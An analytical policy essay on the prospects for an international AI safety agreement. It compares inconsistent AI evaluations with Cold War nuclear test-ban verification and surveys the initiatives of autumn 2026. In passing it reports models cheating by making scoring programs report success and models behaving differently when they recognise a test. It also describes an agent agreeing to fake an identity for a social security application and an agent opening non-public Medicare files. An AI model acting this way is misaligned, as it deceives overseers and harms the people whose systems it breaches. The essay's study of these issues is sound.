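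The guide does not cover tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. It therefore leaves out the tests that a treaty would need most, since the simulated network attack is an agent test and thresholds for biological weapons depend on how much a model helps people. AISI says the network plans to focus on agents next.

Secrecy also makes this harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that, around their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. They did not settle which information testers should share. Canada's institute has since argued for openness, except about sensitive details such as data for biological and cyber tests. Publishing those could help attackers, and developers might train their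 models on the questions. For the most dangerous abilities, a small group of government laboratories may have to share the tests privately, and everyone else would have to trust the group.

### Time horizons and cheating

METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability with time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve to the results to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

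The result depends on how testers score cheating, even though the unit is easy to understand. A model may cheat, for example, by making the scoring program report success without doing the task. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if testers exclude those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

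Modest changes in the success rate can change the horizon a lot. If success falls by 10 percentage points each time tasks double in length, then a 30-point increase in the success rate makes the horizon eight times as long (three doublings).

In June 2026, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The two higher figures are also doubtful because METR had warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

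### Errors that laboratories can share

Laboratories that follow the same scoring rule can still test different things. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve without training. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with other software, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory. Both results are valid, but they describe different combinations of model and software. For a treaty about danger, the higher score is more relevant, because a determined user can add better software too.

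Faulty questions affect every laboratory that uses them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger set that human developers had screened for defects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

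Seah and colleagues found similar faults in the hacking tests. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Such faults can make a model look weaker than it is, and they affect some models more than others.

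A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested models for covert actions such as hiding relevant information from users. They reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) that the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and that this awareness made them take covert actions less often.

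Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In the agent exercise, one agent agreed to invent a false identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It described the task as a simulation that people should use responsibly, and might have refused if it had believed the request was real. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language cases in which agents seemed aware of a simulation.

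Comparing results between laboratories does not reveal an error they all share. If a model behaves well only under observation, ten laboratories that tested it would all report the same reassuring result. Testers need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in real use.

### A limit of 40 hours

Suppose a treaty requires strict safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours but does not specify how to score cheating. Laboratories in two rival countries could both follow the treaty and get different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. One reports 11.3 hours, well under the limit. The other reports 71 hours and accuses the first country of a breach.

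The parties could prevent this dispute by writing one rule for scoring cheating into the treaty, but they would still have to decide which rule best reflects the danger. A model that is skilled at getting round restrictions could seem weak if cheating counts as failure, while counting it as success could credit a model with work it cannot do.

Supporters of an early agreement can reply that a rough measure is good enough if the margin is wide. A scale that may be wrong by five tonnes can still protect a bridge that can hold up to 40 tonnes, if the weight limit is 35 or less. The reply is correct in principle, so the question is how wide the margin would have to be for AI.

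Suppose states want to act before a model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours by any of METR's scoring rules. A laboratory using the rule that gives the lowest figure would have to apply a limit of 40 ÷ 24, or about 1.7 hours. If time horizons double every four months, models reach 1.7 hours about a year and a half before they reach 40. That limit would cover many models that are probably harmless, and their developers would object.

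The other errors are in percentage points and have to be converted, again on the assumption that success falls by 10 points each time tasks double in length. The differences in the table come from tests that have little to do with time horizons, so its last two rows show only rough orders of magnitude.

| What the treaty leaves open | Observed difference | Margin needed | Limit if the danger begins at 40 hours |
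|---|---|---|---|
| How to score cheating | 11.3 to over 270 hours | At least 24 times | 1.7 hours |
| The software around the model | 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 | About 13 times | 3 hours |
| The wording of the instructions | 9 points in the pilot's reading test | About 2 times | 21 hours |

If the treaty left the scoring rule, the software and the wording open, and the errors added up in the worst way, the limit would have to be about four minutes. No government would accept that. If the treaty fixed the scoring rule and the software, a margin of two might cover differences in wording. Faulty questions and chance would require a somewhat larger margin. No margin can cover the error from a model recognising the test, because nobody knows how large that error is.

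Like a compute threshold, a rough measure is better for choosing which models to examine more closely than for deciding who has broken a treaty, because a false accusation could end the agreement. Before negotiators choose a number for any stricter use, they should have each country's laboratory run the full protocol on the same open-weight model and see how much the readings differ.

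## Checking that others comply

Even if every laboratory gets the same reading, a government still has to check whether its rivals are keeping the agreement. In the smallpox campaign, international commissions could travel through a country to confirm that it had no cases. Nuclear rivals were less willing to let each other's inspectors in. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit for underground nuclear tests before they had exchanged the data needed to check compliance well, and they argued about the readings for more than a decade.

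### A limit of 150 kilotons

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so countries went on testing underground. By the early 1970s, both superpowers had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, and they wanted an agreement that would support their improving relations. Timerbaev (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the two sides wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the limit on the size of tests.

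Soviet agencies first wanted a quota of one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. A single limit was easier to check than such a quota, which, according to Timerbaev, would have needed strict monitoring that Moscow was not prepared to accept.

Accounts differ on how the leaders arrived at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An American official told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted 600, that the foreign ministers had settled on 200, and that President Nixon then insisted on 150. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75 and Nixon proposed 100, but his defence secretary would accept nothing below 150. Nobody in either account derived the figure from what instruments could measure. Van der Vink and Paine think the limit appealed to Washington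 mainly because it would hardly hinder the American weapons programme.

The limit did not take effect until 1976. Before then, the United States tested prototypes of new warheads with yields several times the limit, and it assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. A limit on AI training that took effect two years after signature would encourage a similar rush.

### Estimating a yield from far away

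The United States relied on seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. They recorded the first waves from an explosion, and analysts converted the size of the waves into a magnitude, M. They then calculated the yield in kilotons, q, from the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B come from explosions of known yield, in this case American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lets them through more easily. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks larger than an equal one in Nevada unless analysts correct for the difference. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

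The estimates also varied randomly. American experts considered them accurate within a factor of two, so about 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining different types of seismic wave reduces this error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to about 1.5.

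Combining methods does not remove the geological bias, which shifts every reading from a site in the same direction. To correct for it, American analysts needed the true yields of some Soviet tests. The treaty required both sides to exchange such data, but only once it was ratified. President Carter wanted a complete ban instead and withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Later, some senators hesitated to approve it because they doubted the yield estimates. Without ratification, the two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988, although it could have eased those doubts.

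### Accusations of cheating

Once the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction but recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

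Critics of the treaty suspected that officials had used the correction to hide cheating. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the correction had made readings of around 300 kilotons appear compliant, and noted that most of the high readings came from one site in Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh (1987) replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that analysts who neglected geology had overestimated the yields and made false accusations. Either cheating or geology could explain the cluster of high readings, because a geological bias would affect every test at that site.

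The evidence favours the geological explanation. After correction for the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests measured above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce if all the tests had been legal. Van der Vink and Paine, who report this, were not neutral, since they worked for a seismology consortium and an environmental group that both helped set up monitoring stations in the Soviet Union. But a Soviet journal published the yields of past tests in 1989, and the four that could be compared with readings of another type of wave in Norway all agreed with those readings within 30%.

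American officials also disagreed about how much error they could accept. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have had a true yield of 300. However, a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and an equal chance of being measured above 600. If the errors were independent, two such tests would both appear legal about once in 1,600 cases. The Nixon and Ford administrations had reasoned that they would detect sustained cheating and that an occasional large test would gain the Soviet Union little. Reagan's officials replied that most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so even an occasional test of 300 to 450 could be useful.

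### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to measure nuclear explosions on site. Engineers would lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable would indicate the yield. In 1987 American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two governments agreed to jointly measure one explosion in each country. They did so in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan that September.

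In Nevada, the American cables reportedly gave readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The US government said the test had clearly been legal, and the 30% error it had predicted for the cable method could explain the difference. If every reading above the limit had counted as a breach, the US would have been in breach by its own measurements.

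According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two teams' work made ratification possible. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists had mattered more than the measurement methods.

Van der Vink and Paine take a less favourable view of the cable method, which requires advance notice of an explosion and so cannot detect secret tests. They argue that some officials liked it for that reason. They quote a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that time spent on methods irrelevant to a complete ban made it easier to "stave off demands" for one. They also cite the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress and had concluded that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate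 as the cables.

The limit seems to have held during those years despite the distrust, but it was modest. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1987) found that the treaty had helped reduce the size of tests but not their number.

### A network before a treaty

Scientists had meanwhile begun preparing for a complete ban. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of experts in July 1976 to study how countries could cooperate to detect seismic events. The group continued for twenty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. It designed a common monitoring system and tested it three times. The last test began full-scale operation in January 1995 (Ringdal 1996), so negotiators had a working model of seismic monitoring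 when they completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

The treaty's network now has more than 300 stations, which monitor vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. Every signatory can receive the data, so a government does not have to trust a rival's figures. The network detected all six North Korean tests. According to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), it also supports tsunami warnings. This gives governments a reason to value the network even when nobody is testing.

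The treaty is still not in force. According to a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 178 states have ratified it, but these include only 35 of the 44 whose ratification it requires. Until the other nine ratify, nobody can use its provisions for on-site inspection. Twenty years of shared technical work gave governments a common method and a trusted record of events, but did not persuade those nine to ratify.

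### Does measurement settle political disputes?

In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) argue that in many past cases, a quantity each side could verify independently turned political disagreements into manageable coordination problems, even between adversaries. They write about proposals to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, and want states to agree on a measurable cooling effect and make the particles traceable.

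The nuclear cases support a weaker claim. The 150-kiloton limit gave two rivals a clear rule to follow, but they continued their political disagreement by arguing about seismology. The complete test ban has much better monitoring but is not in force. Yahav and colleagues acknowledge this and call technical tools necessary but not sufficient.

Their examples are also illustrations rather than a systematic survey. Most come from agreements that states reached, so they cannot show how often states could measure something but still failed to agree. Three of the four authors work for Stardust Labs, which is developing such particles and would benefit if governments accepted the argument.

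Nuclear inspectors have tracked declared material well but have been weaker at finding what governments hide. Crews evading sanctions switch off their ships' tracking transponders. AI inspectors would have the same difficulty finding undeclared data centres.

### What governments could check in AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many warn that AI is harder to check than nuclear weapons, because software is intangible and changes quickly, and the same system can have civilian and military uses. Seismometers in other countries can also detect a large underground nuclear explosion, while a training run produces no comparable signal.

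Several researchers therefore favour checking the specialised chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can supply. Baker (2023) argues that this could make verification about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons, if states prepare the methods in time. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controlling them does little once a developer has published a model's weights.

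The table compares four possible checks. The entries on readiness are rough judgements.

| Check | What it reveals | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | How much computing power there is, and where | Hidden sites, and what the chips are computing | Details of hardware and security | Visits and spot checks need little new technology, but tamper-resistant monitoring is at an early stage |
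| Declared training runs | Whether a run matches its declared size or data | Undeclared runs, and what the model can do | The scale, data and methods behind a new model | Mostly research |
| Outside experts inside companies | Abilities of unreleased models, and how well safeguards work | Anything the company conceals, and behaviour that changes during tests | Unreleased abilities and research methods | Possible where companies consent, but untried between rivals |
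| Incident reports | Failures in real use | Incidents that nobody notices or reports | Weaknesses in the company's systems and the victim's | Some laws require them, but states share no definition or deadline |

Checking a training run would raise the same kind of question as estimating a yield. Suppose inspectors confirm that a company used 50,000 chips for 90 days and that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the total would be 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips rarely run at full speed. If the inspectors know only that these ran at 30% to 50% of it, the total is between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁶, and the inspectors cannot tell whether the company kept to a limit of 1.5 × 10²⁶. A company with unusually efficient software would also exceed the estimate every time, much as the rock in Kazakhstan raised every reading.

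Inspectors can check a quantity without learning everything about the object. In 1976 the superpowers signed a second treaty, on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. A peaceful device was indistinguishable from a weapon, and the talks took a year and a half. The treaty let foreign observers attend the largest explosions but barred them from the device and from any information about its design. Similarly, AI inspectors might confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model's weights.

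Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre might learn secrets about its hardware and its weaknesses. They also warn that a state could hide a flaw in jointly developed verification tools and use it to fake compliance. Developing the tools openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make this harder.

Evaluators inside a company could see more, including unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit such evaluators. Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest that private auditors could check a company's management and security, while public bodies test the models whose safety matters most. A rival government would still have to decide whether to believe the evaluators' findings, and it is unlikely to get its own people inside the company.

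Incident reporting depends heavily on the company when the victim has not noticed the incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not informed until September. A delay of about three months could use up most of the roughly four months that governments have to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

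An agreement would need to set a deadline for reporting incidents and specify when the reporting period begins. If it begins when the company discovers the incident, a company that rarely checks its records can report very late and still comply. Existing public incident databases do not solve this, because they rely on news articles. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could pass on a warning quickly, but only once somebody has reported the incident.

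### Research that rivals could share

Better methods would help with all four checks, and rivals could develop some of these methods together. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four research areas for the risk that cooperation would make AI more capable in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

They favour verification research because nobody learns how to build a better model from a method for confirming how much computation a developer used. They also favour shared protocols because these mostly write down what both sides already know. For example, rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident or on how to judge a company's safety framework.

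Shared infrastructure carries more risk, because a computing centre for safety research can also train more capable models. Joint work on evaluations can be risky too, because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full abilities may also improve the model, and a realistic hacking test may require sharing details of a country's own networks. Tests for false or biased content avoid these problems, but they reveal little about the abilities governments fear most. Bucknall and colleagues based the ranking on their own analysis of the risks and did not compare the benefits.

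Safety technology is easiest to share when it is simple. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, because it could explain them without revealing weapons secrets. According to a study by Ding that Hatz reviews, more complex technology requires closer cooperation and more trust.

Scientists can sometimes start working on verification before their governments are ready. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan, two years before the official joint experiment. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. They could start by measuring a training run of known size together, using published software and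 data so that neither side risks revealing secrets.

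## Bringing the states that matter into an agreement

Scientists can start measuring before their governments agree, but only governments can commit a country to a target. Which countries an agreement needs depends on what it covers. A limit on the most capable systems needs the United States and China, while a restriction on publishing model weights needs every country with a capable developer. A common testing method can start with any group of countries that have competent laboratories.

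Negotiators must also decide how many states have to join before an agreement takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by all 44 states it names, so any one of them can block it. A treaty on AI could instead take effect once countries with 90% of the world's advanced chips had joined. Only a country with more than 10% of the chips could then block it alone. Without any such condition, the treaty might come into force only among countries that build no frontier models.

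### Five kinds of forum

| Forum | Who is inside | How fast it moves | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty or UN body | Potentially every state | Usually years | A treaty binds the states that ratify it |
| Club of willing states | Those that already agree | Weeks or months for a declaration | Only if the members choose a treaty |
| US-China arrangement | The two countries with most frontier developers | Quick to announce, often slow to carry out | Only if both sides write it that way |
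| Network of testing institutes | Ten members, without China | About a year from joint tests to guidance | No |
| Standards body | National delegations, including American and Chinese ones | Revisions typically every five years | Only where a law refers to the standard |

A UN treaty or agency has the widest reach. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that people anywhere could misuse powerful models and do harm in other countries, and that many societies with the most to gain from AI lack the infrastructure or training to use it. A UN body would give those societies a voice they would not have in a deal between the largest powers. But wide membership does not guarantee much effort. The smallpox programme had a tiny budget even after the unanimous vote of 1959.

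A club can agree sooner because states with objections stay out. In AI, those states include the two whose companies lead the field. A club with a large market could still put pressure on those companies, as the EU can by barring a model from its market. But market rules do not reach a new model that a company uses only in its own laboratories, where a loss of control could well begin. A club's agenda can also spread over many subjects. According to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*, the ministers' list for 2026 covered AI security and openness, the resilience of the digital sector and children's online safety.

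Two countries can draft a treaty quickly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their 1974 limit on nuclear tests, though ratification can take years. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. Other countries would have to accept limits they had not helped set, and the agreement might not survive a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

The testing institutes have more of the necessary expertise than any diplomatic forum, but they cannot commit their governments to act on a result. The ISO and IEC committee on AI has Chinese members, which the institutes' network lacks, but it has no more authority over governments than the institutes do.

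Governments can use more than one forum. For nuclear tests, a group of experts designed the monitoring system and diplomats negotiated the treaty separately. For AI, the testing institutes could design a test, the United States and China could agree on the score at which safeguards become compulsory, and a UN body could open the arrangement to other countries. The institutes would first have to find a way to work with Chinese laboratories.

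### Early promises of shared thresholds

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, nearly 30 governments agreed to set up a scientific network to monitor advances in AI, according to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, acknowledged at the summit that nobody agreed on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise.

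At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments promised to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. In the parallel Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, as Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes. Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. The governments still have no shared threshold, and each company wrote its own, which is why those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ so much.

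The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, largely left thresholds aside. Its statement called for AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", and the first 61 countries to sign included China, France and India, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The United States and Britain did not sign. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* criticised the statement for having no deadline for binding laws and no clear capability thresholds. Negotiators often make a text vaguer to attract more signatures, but in this case the vagueness put off Britain, one of the countries with the most experience in testing models.

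### The call by 22 leaders

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister signed it, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. Most of the other signatories are heads of government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain.

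They refer to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
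3. UN member states should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text of the call contains less than that comparison suggests. The leaders did not choose a capability, decide who would measure it or settle what states would do once they had convened. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. The leaders also did not ask companies to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out.

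The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Even in the testing network, only five of the ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore) had a leader among the signatories.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and others online. They included leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list contained no official EU representative, despite the EU's role in making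 common rules.

The meeting ended with a text that has two names. It is a "call" in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Press reports also give different numbers of companies, because executives from seven companies attended but ten companies signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

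- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Five of the six states had already signed in September, so France was the only state the Paris Call added. The Call is new because two leading frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed alongside governments. Google and Meta did not sign, as the Canadian news site BetaKit notes. No Chinese company signed either.

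ABC Color gives the fullest account of the commitments. Governments, developers and researchers are to set up a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, building on the work of the testing network. Evaluations are to focus on loss of control and malicious use, especially in cyber attacks and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to improve early warning of serious incidents and to study whether to create a new mechanism for international cooperation.

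Developers promised to disclose the known capabilities, limitations and risks of their models, admit qualified independent experts and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments are to give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

These commitments are more specific than the September call, but the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). The repository may be the most useful part, but readers could compare the results only if it included each laboratory's token limits, software and scoring rules as well as its scores.

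Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign. Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states might monitor models in different ways. Prime Minister Burnham wants to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 is a more promising forum in one respect, because the United States and China are both members.

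### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never stated this before. Biden had two months left in office. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that Xi proposed AI as one of several areas for joint work when he met President Trump in October 2025, but that it was unclear how the White House had responded.

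The Americans made the next proposal on 20 September 2026, when Bessent suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that he said the two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other. Within a week, Trump and Xi had met in Washington, and the White House had announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. Both governments confirmed the channel, and analysts told CBS News (2026), in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that working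 groups of this kind could stop disputes from escalating.

The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to the American broadcaster VOA (2026), which cites Reuters. Senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly.

On 15 November, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories will act together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology, and protect ports, energy supplies and computer networks. The declaration does not limit what a model may be able to do or require anyone to test one, though it is easy to confuse with a safety agreement. Asked about it, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive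 groupings" in AI, in VOA's paraphrase. On 16 November, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought minimal safeguards were a good thing. When reporters asked what these would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

Bessent described a more specific understanding the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A single drone strike would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear whether involvement means approving each action or only supervising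 the system. VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

Unwritten understandings between these two governments have a poor record. The Diplomat noted in 2025 that several informal deals had collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. The term "super intelligence" could also cause trouble, because the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, while researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. If a treaty used the term without defining it, a government could argue that the treaty did not apply to any existing model.

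### Numbers, tests and dates

The table shows how far the four safety initiatives of autumn 2026 are from a technical target.

| Initiative | States | Number | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call by 22 leaders, 21 September | 20, and the European Commission | None | Asks for tests before release but names none | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | 2 | None | None | Next meeting by November |
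| Paris Call, 9 November | 6, with ten companies | None announced | Plans a common framework but names no test | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding, 19 November | 2 | None | None | None |

The only date given is for a meeting. Like most prohibitions, a rule that humans must take part in military decisions can work without a number, but it still has to define what counts as taking part.

The September call, the Paris Call and the US-China channel all provide for reports of serious incidents, so a shared definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting it would be the easiest technical details to add. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said the United States and China would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. If they share these methods, American and Chinese testers could compare results, which neither call can bring about without the two countries.

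### Disagreements about what is missing

Governments and their critics point to different gaps among the seven conditions for a lasting target.

The 22 leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Their proposals deal mainly with the fourth and sixth conditions, since an international institution would help check compliance and mandatory testing would bind the companies. They leave the second condition, choosing the target, for later. Some campaigners for international red lines have deliberately done the same, because they expect negotiators to settle the exact wording and feared that a badly chosen line would make their appeal fail. This is a sensible way to collect signatures, but the signatures don't show whether the signatories would accept the same line.

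Researchers who have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence concede that it would sacrifice useful capabilities, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race. In the US Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. American policy could therefore change with a new Congress or president, though it would be unwise to plan a treaty on that assumption.

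Those who want shared science first think the missing condition is the third, a measure that gives the same result everywhere. Takaichi's emphasis on risk assessment is close to this view. Two bodies already assess the science for governments: the group of experts behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which released a brief on safety and the loss of human control in September 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed this brief and the leaders' call, and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He evidently thinks an institution can be discussed before the science is finished.

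Such panels review evidence and do not set limits. They could still change what states want to do if they located the danger as precisely as participants in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments needed in order to cooperate, but scientists are nowhere near that precision for AI. Waiting for it would also be a problem, because companies would release many new models if it took as long as the twenty years seismologists spent preparing the nuclear test ban.

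The Trump administration rejects the first condition, since it does not expect the United States to gain from a global limit. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and calls AI "almost completely good", though he concedes it has "some bad elements". Sedensky reports that Trump also argues slowing down would help China catch up. Bessent adds that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use.

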